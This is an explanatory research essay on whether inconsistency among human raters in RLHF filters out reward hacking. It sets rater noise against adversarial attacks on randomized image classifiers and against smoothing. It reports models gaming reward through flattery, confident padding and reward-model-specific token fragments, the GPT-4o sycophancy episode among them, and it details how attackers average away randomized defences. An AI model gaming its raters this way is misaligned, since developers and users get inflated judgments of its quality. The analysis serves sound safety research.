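# Does noise in raters' judgments protect against exploits? Smoothing, narrow tricks and broad ones

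## Noisy raters and the search for high approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It helped turn programs that merely continue a text into chat assistants such as ChatGPT, and developers still use it alongside newer methods that check answers automatically. The raters are inconsistent. Two raters may give the same answer different marks, and one rater may mark it differently a few hours later. This inconsistency might be useful, because a model in training tends to learn tricks that win undeserved approval, and a trick may work less well on raters whose judgments vary. People who have considered the question disagree on whether inconsistency helps in this way.

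### The training loop

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays out the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Engineers take a model that has learned to predict text and teach it to answer questions. They then collect comparisons: a rater sees two answers to one prompt and marks which is better, often on a scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better". On these comparisons they train a reward model, a second network that reads an answer and returns a single number, its prediction of approval. After that the loop proper begins:

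1. The language model writes several answers to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores each one.
3. An update rule shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The loop then repeats with new prompts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same steps, with a score that combines several signals, including whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

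Raters therefore seldom judge outputs within the training loop itself. Their noise enters through the earlier comparisons used to train the reward model, or through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press. Language models now do part of the rating too, and Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and machine judgments in the latest systems.

Most developers also charge the model for moving away from where it started. If $r_\theta(y)$ is the reward model's score for an answer $y$, training pushes up

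$$r_\theta(y) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where the second term measures how far the model's probabilities $\pi$ have drifted from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\lambda$ sets the price of drifting. A high price keeps the search close to home. It does not change what the search is for.

Training is a search for high approval, but it doesn't require the model to intend anything. Random sampling produces varied answers, raters' scores rank them, and the update reinforces whatever the higher-scoring answers have in common. The update doesn't take into account why an answer scored well, so it reinforces a correct answer and one that only sounds correct equally if they get the same score.

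Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) defined the resulting danger precisely in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. The proxy is the score that training uses, and the true reward is what the designers care about. The pair is hackable if there are two ways of behaving, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that $\pi'$ scores higher than $\pi$ on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner, who rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen gives a proxy score of 0 and a true score of 2, while cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both. A search that moves from the first plan to the second raises the proxy score but halves the owner's benefit. If the owner had rewarded both the attic and the bedroom, no such pair of plans would exist, so an incomplete proxy is sometimes safe.

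Optimizing a proxy is rarely safe. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every randomized way of behaving is allowed, a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, meaning it ranks no behavior above another. Otherwise, some change in behavior raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. Whether a training run makes such a change depends on where the run starts and how far it goes. A rise in the measured score while true quality stalls or falls is usually called reward hacking.

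### A rater's score and its average

Write a rater's score as $a(y, w)$. Here $y$ is the response, and $w$ stands for everything random about the rater and the occasion: who happened to draw this response, how tired she was, what she had read just before, which sentences her eye skipped. The expected approval of a response is the average over all of that,

$$A(y) = \mathbb{E}_w[a(y, w)].$$

Let $q(y)$ be the response's true quality on the same scale. Then any single score splits into three parts:

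$$a(y, w) = q(y) + \underbrace{[A(y) - q(y)]}_{b(y)} + \underbrace{[a(y, w) - A(y)]}_{\text{noise}}.$$

The noise averages to zero for every response because $A$ is the average. Averaging does not remove $b(y)$, the amount by which raters as a group overrate or underrate the response. An exploit is a feature of a response that raises approval without raising $q$. Exploits are possible only because $b$ differs between responses, since a constant $b$ would shift every score equally.

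Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made the split between bias and noise familiar in their book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021). Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, restate its central equation: mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. In the notation above, for one response,

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[(a(y,w) - q(y))^2\big] = b(y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_w\big(a(y,w)\big).$$

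Bias and noise are equally bad for someone who wants accurate verdicts, but they affect a search for high approval very differently. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, picture teams of five friends at a shooting arcade, where each person fires one shot from the team's shared rifle. If a team's shots all land in the same wrong place, an onlooker can predict roughly where the next one will go, which isn't possible if the shots are scattered. Training exploits this kind of predictability in raters' errors.

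Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, give the corresponding definitions for the automatic checkers that grade mathematics and code. An error is random if, given whether the answer is correct, it does not depend on the question or the response. It is systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones, because no such property causes a random error.

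The definitions also apply to people, but whether a person's error is systematic depends partly on whose scores the model sees. Suppose one rater favors cricket metaphors. A model trained on his scores alone faces a systematic error and can learn to talk about cricket. In a pool of a thousand raters, some of whom dislike cricket, the same preference may average out and look like noise. Wahid and colleagues make the general point that a psychological bias adds to the bias term if most people share it and to the noise term if it differs from person to person. Shared errors, which most raters make in the same direction, stay systematic however large the pool grows.

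Errors can also look like noise while depending on features of what the rater sees. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies such errors and argues that they are especially likely when language models act as raters, since these models tend to favour what is salient over what matters to the task. Such errors are systematic by Gupta and Joshi's definition, even when they are called noise.

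### Where the randomness enters

Randomness can strike a judgment early or late. Suppose $s(y)$ is the mark a fully attentive rater would give. With score noise,

$$a(y, w) = s(y) + \varepsilon(w),$$

where $\varepsilon$ averages to zero and has nothing to do with the response. The rater thinks "seven" and, out of a slip or a good mood, writes eight. With perception noise,

$$a(y, w) = s(v(y, w)),$$

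where $v(y, w)$ is the version of the response that actually registered with the rater: one paragraph skipped, a phrase misread, a caveat forgotten by the end. The rater then marks that version perfectly steadily.

Suppose a response ends with a compliment worth three points to anyone who reads it, but only one rater in three reads to the end. Under this perception noise, the compliment raises expected approval by one point. Under score noise of any size, it raises expected approval by three points, because every rater reads the compliment and the errors added afterwards cancel on average. Both kinds of noise average to zero around $A(y)$, but only score noise is sure to average to zero around $s(y)$. Much of the argument about whether noise protects against exploits depends on which of these averages a person has in mind.

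Psychologists distinguished between the two well before anyone trained chatbots. Sundh, Millroth and colleagues (2025), in *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, describe two families of models for how a person chooses between gambles. In one, the person chooses by a fixed rule but perceives the inputs, such as a 50 percent chance or a prize of 100 dollars, slightly differently each time. In the other, the person weighs chance and prize precisely and has a fixed preference, and randomness affects only how they report it.

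Lasting differences between raters are another part of $w$. A person who consistently dislikes bullet points is not noisy herself. She adds to the spread of scores only because chance decides whether she or someone else rates the response.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein sort noise differently, by how long it lasts and what it attaches to. Level noise is a rater's consistent generosity or severity. Pattern noise is the way raters differ over particular cases, and it includes occasion noise, which comes from passing conditions such as fatigue or time pressure. With $w$ split into the rater $r$ and the occasion $o$, the scheme becomes

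$$a(y, r, o) = A(y) + \ell(r) + p(y, r) + e(y, r, o),$$

with $\ell$ for level, $p$ for the stable part of pattern noise and $e$ for the occasion. Each of the last three terms averages to zero over the pool. The scheme cuts across the distinction between score and perception noise, as the examples in the table show.

| Kind of noise | A rater of chatbot answers who... | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
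| Level | gives every answer a point more than her colleagues do | The score |
| Stable pattern | always marks down bullet points, or never reads footnotes | Her taste, or her habits of reading |
| Occasion | is tired this evening | The score, if she marks everything lower; perception, if she starts to skim |

Level noise matters least for RLHF. When one rater compares two answers, her generosity applies to both and cancels out. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony recommends relative judgments to managers for much the same reason. Pattern noise does not cancel this way, because it depends on which answers the rater is comparing.

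Sibony says in McKinsey Quarterly that about three-quarters of a performance rating at work has nothing to do with performance. Rating an employee is a vaguer job than rating a paragraph, so that figure can't be assumed to apply to paragraphs. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* applies the level and pattern categories to the human labels of two test sets for AI systems. It reports non-trivial noise in both, enough to change the estimated performance of systems such as ChatGPT, often by statistically significant margins. Lambert describes ChatGPT once asking him to choose between two answers with almost the same content, a case in which a user's choice is close to random.

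### Narrow and broad exploits

A narrow exploit stops working when the wording, the rater or the rater's state changes slightly. For example, a rater at the end of a long shift might gratefully give full marks to an answer that opens with "You can stop reading after the first line", but the same line would irritate her the next morning. A broad exploit keeps working across such changes. A confident tone, for instance, pleases most people on most days and can be conveyed in many different wordings.

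Lambert describes two reported failures that look like examples of the two classes. Models learn to write long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and they learn to repeat rare words or word fragments that raise the reward model's score because of some accident in its training. The long, confident answers would probably impress a human rater too, but the repeated fragments would work only on the particular reward model with that accident in its training.

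Flattery is the best-known broad exploit. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that praised users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company began to withdraw it three days later. The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI wrote that such feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had likely amplified the shift. The company suspected that this change had combined with others to cause the problem. Users in a small trial before release seemed to like the update, a result that a quirk of one tired rater could not have produced.

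A claim that an exploit is broad is incomplete unless it specifies what the exploit is broad over. An exploit can be broad over wordings (it still works when paraphrased), over raters (it works on other people) or over a single rater's states (it works on her tomorrow), and it can be broad in one of these respects but narrow in another. A private joke may delight one person in any wording and any mood but amuse no one else, while a famous line of verse may move a whole audience but lose its effect if one word is out of place. A reward model normally returns the same number for the same text, so an exploit against it can work every time the text is repeated exactly and still fail when a comma changes.

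### Three views of the noise

One view is that noise does not affect the search. Zero-mean noise does not change which response has the highest expected approval, and a search that averages over enough scores will find that response anyway. Expectation over transformation (EOT), an attack that optimizes the average output of a randomized system, gets past defences that rely on chance in much the same way. A second view is that noise acts as a filter, because a trick that needs exact conditions loses most of its value once those conditions vary. Randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to a classifier's input and takes the average or majority output, uses the same idea. The most pessimistic view is that narrow tricks do fade, but averaging over raters then favours the tricks that remain, which work on most people most of the time.

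These views differ on three points. The first is whether noise matters when the average score stays the same, given that real training uses a limited number of scores and never the average itself. The second is whether the exploits that real searches find are narrow or broad. The third is whether human noise smooths, as a skimming reader's does, or consists mostly of stray marks and settled tastes.

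## The case that zero-mean noise leaves the best response unchanged

Training for approval favours responses that score well on average, and zero-mean noise cancels out in an average. On this view, if a flattering answer has the highest expected approval among steady raters, it still has the highest when the raters become erratic. The claim has a short proof and a practical counterpart in computer security, where researchers have been attacking randomised image classifiers since 2017.

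### The proof

Suppose a rater's mark for a response $y$ is $A(y) + e(y, w)$, where $A(y)$ is the expected approval and the error $e$ averages to zero for every response. Taking the average over raters and occasions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_w[A(y) + e(y,w)] = A(y) + \mathbb{E}_w[e(y,w)] = A(y).$$

The expected scores of any two responses $y$ and $y'$ therefore differ by $A(y) - A(y')$, as they would without the error. So the ranking stays the same, including which response is best.

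The errors can have any size and distribution, and both can vary from one response to another. But the errors must average to zero for each response, not just over the whole set. If raters mark long answers a point too high and short answers a point too low, the errors cancel over the set, yet a model can still raise its score by writing longer answers.

The proof has real content for score noise, where $A(y)$ equals the attentive rater's mark $s(y)$, though it can look like a tautology because expected approval is an average by definition. Adding marking slips and passing moods to steady marks does not change which response scores highest on average, even when that response wins by an exploit.

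A model in training spreads its probabilities over many responses instead of choosing one, but the result carries over, even with the drift penalty. For any way of behaving $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,\mathbb{E}_w[A(y) + e(y,w)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[A(y)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The noise drops out of the first term, and the second term never contained any.

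### Climbing an average

The proof shows that the best response stays where it was, but not that a search can find it when every single reading is noisy. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the averaging attack EOT to solve this problem for image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with a small alteration that makes a classifier mislabel it. Early examples were fragile, and a change of angle or lighting often restored the correct label. Athalye and colleagues therefore searched for an altered image $x'$ that would earn a chosen wrong label $c$ on average over a whole distribution $T$ of random changes. They maximized

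$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(c \mid t(x'))\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big],$$

where the second term charges for visible differences from the original image $x$, much as the drift penalty charges a language model.

The method relies on a fact from calculus. A gradient tells an attacker which way to change each pixel, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. If the defence picks among $n$ equally likely transformations $t_1, \dots, t_n$, and $f$ is the wrong label's score, then

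$$\nabla \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(t_i(x))\right] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \big[f(t_i(x))\big].$$

Suppose the attacker can adjust only the brightness of one patch, and the defence crops each image in one of three ways, with equal chances, before the classifier receives it. At the current brightness, brightening the patch changes the wrong label's score at a rate of $5$ under the first cropping, $-4$ under the second and $2$ under the third. An attacker who draws only the second cropping will mistakenly darken the patch. The average slope is $(5 - 4 + 2)/3 = 1$, so the attacker should brighten it. A step of 0.1 raises the score by 0.5 under the first cropping and 0.2 under the third, and lowers it by 0.4 under the second, an average gain of 0.1. The attacker then draws fresh croppings at the new brightness and takes another step.

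Real defences have too many transformations to list, so the attacker samples a few at each step. In the example, an estimate from ten random draws points in the right direction about four times in five, and an estimate from a hundred draws almost always does. Occasional wrong steps don't matter much, because later steps correct them.

Athalye and colleagues tried this on 1,000 photographs, with random rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness changes and pixel noise. They then tested each altered image under 1,000 new random transformations, and the classifier returned the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time on average. They also printed a plastic turtle with an altered shell pattern and photographed it from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two.

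Reinforcement learning has the same property without anyone designing an attack. A standard way to compute the update for a model with parameters $\theta$ uses the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[a(y,w)] = \mathbb{E}\big[a(y,w)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

Each training update is a response's mark multiplied by the direction that would make that response more likely. Suppose the mark is $A(y) + e(y,w)$, where $A(y)$ is the noiseless mark and $e(y,w)$ is the error. The direction depends only on the response, and the error averages to zero for each response, so the error's contribution to the update also averages to zero. A single mark may move the model the wrong way, but the average update is the same as it would be with noiseless marks.

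The parallel is incomplete because a random crop changes the image before the classifier judges it, so it corresponds to perception noise, not score noise. EOT's success shows that a search can find the input that does best on average over the randomness. It doesn't show that the same input would have done best without the randomness, since averaging over nearby inputs can change which input does best.

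### The record of randomized defences

Randomized defences have mostly failed against attackers who knew about them, which suggests that chance does not hide a classifier's weaknesses from a search. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) reported early evidence of this in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, a study of networks that label every pixel of a scene. Transforming the image before classification helped markedly when the attack ignored the transformation, but only marginally when the attacker took it into account.

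Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. Seven of them deprived the attacker of useful gradients, through randomness or through operations that have no gradient. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly.

Stochastic activation pruning is a randomized defense that switches off some of a network's units at random each time it classifies an image. Its designers had tested it against an attack that took one step along one noisy gradient. Athalye and colleagues took repeated steps and averaged ten gradients at each one. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, fell to 0%, although no pixel changed by more than 3.1% of its range.

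The other defence resized each image at random and padded the edges with zeros. Its designers had attacked it using a small, fixed set of random patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. EOT draws new patterns at each step, so the attacker never has to process them all at once, and it reduced accuracy to 0.0%. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten, so the alterations did not depend on a lucky random pattern.

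The Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a more ambitious defence from 2019, applies many image changes, such as crops, blurs and compression, in random order and at random strengths. Its designers reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 88.1% without an attack and 52.3% under the kind of attack its designers had used, in which small neural networks stood in for the transformations when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 25.2% when the attack used exact gradients wherever these existed. More than half of the accuracy that survived the first attack was therefore due to that attack's poor gradients.

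Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this type that they could, using only transformations with proper gradients and tuning their strengths automatically. Ordinary EOT lowered its accuracy on Imagenette only from 89.0% to 70.8%, while their own attack lowered it to 6.3%. Their attack used a different measure of success that made gradients from different random draws agree more closely. It also added momentum, which carries part of each step into the next so that random errors partly cancel. On CIFAR-10, the same improvements lowered accuracy only from 33.8% to 29.9%. The Imagenette result supports the proof's conclusion because the weakness was still there despite the noise, but it also qualifies that conclusion because the noise kept ordinary EOT from finding most of the weakness.

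In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues attacked BaRT with its original transformations on CIFAR-10, again combining averaging with momentum. Accuracy fell to 3.4% when the defence applied one transformation, 15% when it applied five and 43.5% when it applied ten. The 43.5% figure may mean that ten transformations removed most of the small alterations that work on average, or it may mean only that they made the search too slow.

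Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 follow a similar pattern. In *DRIFT* (2025), BaRT's accuracy falls below 10% on two network designs under adaptive attack, though that paper proposes a rival defence, which is a reason to attack BaRT hard. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tests its own randomized defence against an attacker who averages over as many as eight random views per step. The defence does slightly better than an unprotected model, but its advantage is far larger against attackers who build their images on a different model. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which also evaluates its own randomized classifier, reports that accuracy keeps falling as the attack lengthens from 10 to 100 steps, so a short attack would have overstated the classifier's robustness.

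*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) objects to EOT as a test of defences built on diffusion models, networks that generate images by removing noise step by step. It argues that EOT optimizes an alteration for the average over random draws, while the defender uses one particular draw, so the attacker optimizes against a slightly different defence from the one he faces. The best alterations for different draws are almost uncorrelated (0.08 on average), so an attacker who knew the draw in advance could do much better than EOT suggests.

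That is a serious objection for a security engineer concerned with the worst case. It matters less for a model in training, which is optimized for average success and has no information about which rater will judge its answer or in what mood. Still, the low correlation suggests that an alteration suited to the average may be much weaker than one suited to a single draw.

### What noise costs the search

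Defenders of randomness can reasonably reply that even if noise leaves the best response unchanged, it makes that response harder to find, and searches have limited resources.

Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, measured how much harder randomness makes an attack. They attacked three randomized defences on 100 images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and recorded how confident the classifier became in the wrong label. Without randomness, its confidence reached 80% in fewer than 20 steps. With randomness, reaching even 60% took between 20 and 140 steps, depending on the defence and the amount of noise. The alterations to the images also had to be larger. On the paper's scale, a change below 0.02 was enough against the deterministic defences, while the two defences that added noise to the pixels required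 changes above 0.025 at the lower noise setting and above 0.035 at the higher one. The attacks still succeeded against all three defences, and the paper concludes that randomness makes them moderately harder.

The extra steps and the extra distortion probably have different causes. Noisy gradients slow down any search, wherever the randomness enters. The need for larger alterations is better explained by randomness in the input, because the alteration has to work on many versions of the image. Athalye and colleagues also needed larger alterations in their 2017 experiments when they widened the range of transformations. Pure score noise doesn't create this need, because it leaves the best response and its distance from the starting point unchanged.

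For an attacker who can see a classifier's outputs but not its internal workings, noise is a greater obstacle. Such an attacker estimates a gradient by nudging the input slightly, submitting both versions and comparing the scores. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied a defence that adds fresh random noise of size $\nu$ to every input it receives. If the attacker's nudge has size $\mu$, the comparison is

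$$f(x + \mu u + \nu v_1) - f(x + \nu v_2),$$

where $u$ is the attacker's chosen direction and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the defender's random ones. When $\nu$ is much larger than $\mu$, the difference mostly reflects the defender's noise.

Qin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected number of queries that grows in proportion to $(\nu/\mu + 0.71)^2$, where $\nu$ is the size of the noise and $\mu$ the size of the attacker's nudges. The bound is about six times its noise-free value when the two sizes are equal, and about 230 times when the noise is ten times larger. An attacker can respond with larger nudges, and when the noise and the nudges were both 0.01, the defence stopped almost none of the attacks of one common type. However, larger nudges give a less accurate estimate of the slope. When Qin and colleagues raised the nudge from 0.01 to 0.05, the failure rates of two attacks on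 ImageNet rose from about 5% to 23% and 26%.

The attacker can also submit the same input several times and average the scores. If single scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and their errors are independent, the average of $k$ scores has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, so reducing the noise tenfold takes a hundred times as many scores. Suppose two chatbot answers differ by 0.1 points in expected approval and single scores have a standard deviation of one point. With Gaussian noise, one score for each answer ranks them correctly 53% of the time. A hundred scores for each raises this to 76%, and 800 for each raises it to 98%.

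An attacker with a fixed number of queries can take only a tenth as many steps if they average ten queries at each point. Even so, *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that averaging five or ten queries per point can weaken randomized defences even when the total number of queries stays the same, although the defence it proposes still held up better than the alternatives.

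In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) present a defence that multiplies a classifier's raw scores by a random positive factor, which leaves the chosen label unchanged but makes the reported confidence wrong. They report that it improves robustness against one leading query attack by up to 80%, and that an attacker who tries to average out the noise needs considerably more queries. With two classes, however, a larger true margin between the scores gives a higher confidence under every positive scaling, and therefore a higher average confidence. An attacker who averaged enough queries would still be optimising toward the same input.

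*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) goes further by replacing randomness as the main protection with a fixed bias in the scores, which steers the attacker in the wrong direction every time. Averaging reduces variance but doesn't remove a fixed bias, and in the paper's tests this defence outlasted random scaling against the stronger of two adaptive attacks. The paper notes that the comparison doesn't prove the bias was the cause, but that explanation fits the distinction between bias and noise, because a lasting defence has to change the average. Human raters also have biases, but these aren't designed to point away from exploits.

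How much the difficulty of search matters depends on who is searching. Athalye and colleagues argued in 2018 that a defence which takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one which takes one second, because a security engineer can't assume that the attacker will run out of time. RLHF does have such a limit, since developers buy a finite number of human judgments, but it applies mainly to collecting those judgments. A trained reward model can easily score millions of the language model's answers, and any noise that survived in the reward model is by then a fixed error, which more queries won't average away.

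### Where the proof stops

The proof concerns the average mark, but much real feedback consists of clicks and choices, which do not depend on the average alone.

Suppose a user forms an impression of an answer and clicks thumbs-up if the impression exceeds some threshold $t$. Across users and occasions, let the impression follow a Gaussian bell curve with mean $u$ and spread $s$. The chance of a thumbs-up is then

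$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{u - t}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. A plain answer with $u = 0$ and $s = 1$ competes with a worse but more divisive one with $u = -0.5$ and $s = 3$. If the threshold is $t = 1$, the plain answer gets a thumbs-up with probability $\Phi(-1)$, or 16%, and the divisive answer with probability $\Phi(-0.5)$, or 31%. The noise in the impressions averages to zero for both answers, yet the worse one gets almost twice as many clicks. If users are easier to please and the threshold is $t = -1$, the order reverses, and the plain answer wins by 84% to 57%. In this example the two click rates are equal at $t = 0.25$, and above that threshold the divisive answer leads.

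The proof's algebra is correct. If a click counts as 1 and no click as 0, the average score is the click rate, and adding zero-mean noise to the scores doesn't change it. But noise in raters' impressions averages out of the mean impression without averaging out of the click rate. The proof carries over to impressions only if every answer has the same spread, because $\Phi$ then ranks answers by $u$ alone.

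When spreads differ, noise can even create an exploit. If an answer has $u = 0$ and the threshold is 1, raising its spread from 1 to 3 lifts its click rate from 16% to 37% without improving the average impression. A model trained on such clicks would gain by becoming more divisive, perhaps through bolder opinions or riskier jokes, as long as its typical answer fell short of the threshold. If its typical answer cleared the threshold, training would favour safe, uncontroversial answers.

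Marks on a limited scale can go wrong in a similar way. On a scale that stops at 10, raters can't mark an answer that deserves 10 too high, but they can mark it too low. If they would otherwise err by two points upward half the time and two points downward the other half, they give it 10 and 8, for an average of 9. It then loses to an answer that every rater marks 9.5.

Direct comparisons are safer. If two answers have independent Gaussian noise, the first wins with probability

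$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_1 - u_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

which is above one half whenever $u_1$ is greater than $u_2$. Noise brings the result closer to a coin toss but never reverses the favourite. The plain answer beats the divisive one 56% of the time.

The problem returns when developers rank answers by how often each beats a fixed pool of opponents. The opponents then act like a threshold with some spread of its own. The table shows the results for the same two answers against pools whose impressions have a spread of 1.

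| Measure | Plain answer ($u = 0$, $s = 1$) | Divisive answer ($u = -0.5$, $s = 3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up rate, threshold at 1 | 16% | 31% |
| Thumbs-up rate, threshold at −1 | 84% | 57% |
| Wins against each other | 56% | 44% |
| Wins against a strong pool (mean 1) | 24% | 32% |
| Wins against a weak pool (mean −1) | 76% | 56% |

The divisive answer beats strong opponents more often than the plain answer does, even though it loses to the plain answer more than half the time. This happens only when the opponent pool's mean is above about 0.4, so it shouldn't arise when the opponents are about as good as the plain answer.

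The guarantee for direct comparisons also relies on the bell curve's symmetry. Suppose every rater gives one answer 0, while another answer gets 1 from 60% of raters and −2 from the other 40%. The second answer averages −0.2, and the noise around that average has zero mean, but the answer still wins 60% of the comparisons. An answer with a lower average can therefore win if most raters slightly prefer it, even when the rest strongly dislike it.

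## The case that noise smooths away narrow exploits

Adding zero-mean noise to raters' marks doesn't change which response is best, but noise in how raters perceive a response changes its expected approval. A trick that depends on one exact phrase gets less approval on average when raters often misread that phrase, while a confident tone comes across even to a careless reader. On this view, inconsistent raters filter out narrow exploits, and averaging more scores during a search only gives a more accurate estimate of how little approval those exploits get.

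### How perception noise blurs the marks

Take a simplified response that a single number $x$ describes, such as how strongly it is worded. An attentive rater would give it the mark $s(x)$. Under perception noise, a real rater marks the response as if it were at $x + d$, where $d$ is a random error that averages to zero. Expected approval is therefore

$$A(x) = \mathbb{E}_d[s(x + d)],$$

an average of the attentive marks at nearby points. Photo software blurs a picture in the same way.

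Suppose an attentive rater would give marks of 0, 9, 0, 5, 5 and 5 to six versions of an answer, each worded a little more strongly than the last. A real rater is equally likely to perceive the version in front of her, the one before it or the one after it. The version worth 9 then averages $(0 + 9 + 0)/3 = 3$, while the middle version of the three worth 5 still averages 5. Their order reverses even though she overestimates the strength of the wording as often as she underestimates it. With score noise instead, the version worth 9 would still average 9.

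A bell-shaped peak gives a more general formula. Let the attentive marks be $s(x) = h\,e^{-x^2/2w^2}$, a peak of height $h$ and width $w$, and let $d$ be Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Blurring spreads the peak out but preserves the area under it, which is proportional to height times width. The new width is $\sqrt{w^2 + \sigma^2}$, because the variances of independent Gaussians add. The new height must therefore be

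$$h \cdot \frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2 + \sigma^2}}.$$

A peak twice as wide as the noise keeps 89% of its height, and a peak a tenth as wide as the noise keeps 10%.

Real answers vary in many respects at once. If the noise affects $n$ of them independently, the peak's height is multiplied by one such factor for each. A peak with the same width $w$ in every direction therefore keeps a fraction $\big(w/\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}\big)^n$ of its height.

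### An example with three peaks

Suppose a model can write three kinds of answer, far enough apart that their blurred peaks don't overlap. An honest answer has height 6 and width 3. A broad exploit, perhaps a confident tone, has height 7 and width 2. A narrow exploit has height 10 and width 0.1. The table gives the expected approval at the top of each peak.

| Noise | Honest answer | Broad exploit | Narrow exploit |
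|---|---|---|---|
| None, or score noise of any size | 6.00 | 7.00 | 10.00 |
| Perception noise, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 6.00 | 6.99 | 7.07 |
| Perception noise, $\sigma = 1$ | 5.69 | 6.26 | 1.00 |
| Perception noise, $\sigma = 2$ | 4.99 | 4.95 | 0.50 |
| Perception noise, $\sigma = 1$, in ten dimensions | 3.54 | 2.29 | almost 0 |

The narrow exploit loses first place once the noise slightly exceeds the exploit's width, and at $\sigma = 1$ it ranks last. But the broad exploit ranks first at that noise level, so the model still ends up with an exploit.

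In one dimension, the honest answer overtakes the broad exploit only when $\sigma$ exceeds about 1.91. With more dimensions, less noise is enough, because the honest answer's small advantage in width counts once for each dimension. At $\sigma = 1$, the honest answer is already ahead with three dimensions, and with ten it leads by 3.54 to 2.29.

Under very strong noise, the peaks rank by height times width, or by $h w^n$ in $n$ dimensions. In one dimension, this product is 18 for the honest answer, 14 for the broad exploit and 1 for the narrow one. The honest answer can therefore overtake a taller exploit only if its peak is wide enough to make up for the difference in height. Peaks of equal width shrink by the same factor, so no amount of noise reverses their order.

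A narrow exploit can survive smoothing if it is tall enough. *Gaussian smoothing gradient descent for minimizing functions (GSmoothGD)* (Starnes, Dereventsov and Webster, 2024) describes Gaussian blurring as removing shallow dips regardless of width, and contrasts it with a different kind of smoothing that removes narrow dips regardless of depth. In the example at $\sigma = 1$, the narrow exploit would need a height of about 63 to tie with the broad one. It can't reach that height on a scale that ends at 10, so limited rating scales make the filter more effective.

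Noise can smooth away an exploit that is narrow in only one dimension. Suppose a trick of height 10 has width 3 in nine dimensions but only 0.1 in the tenth. At $\sigma = 1$ its smoothed height is 0.62, compared with 3.54 for the honest answer. So a trick that depends on one exact detail is fragile, provided that raters misperceive that detail.

These figures show what blurring can do, but the outcome depends on the widths chosen for the example.

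### Randomized smoothing and its guarantee

Randomized smoothing uses random noise to defend image classifiers. In its standard form, a classifier labels many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise added to every pixel, and the most common label becomes the output. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must alter an image to change that label, however he finds the alteration.

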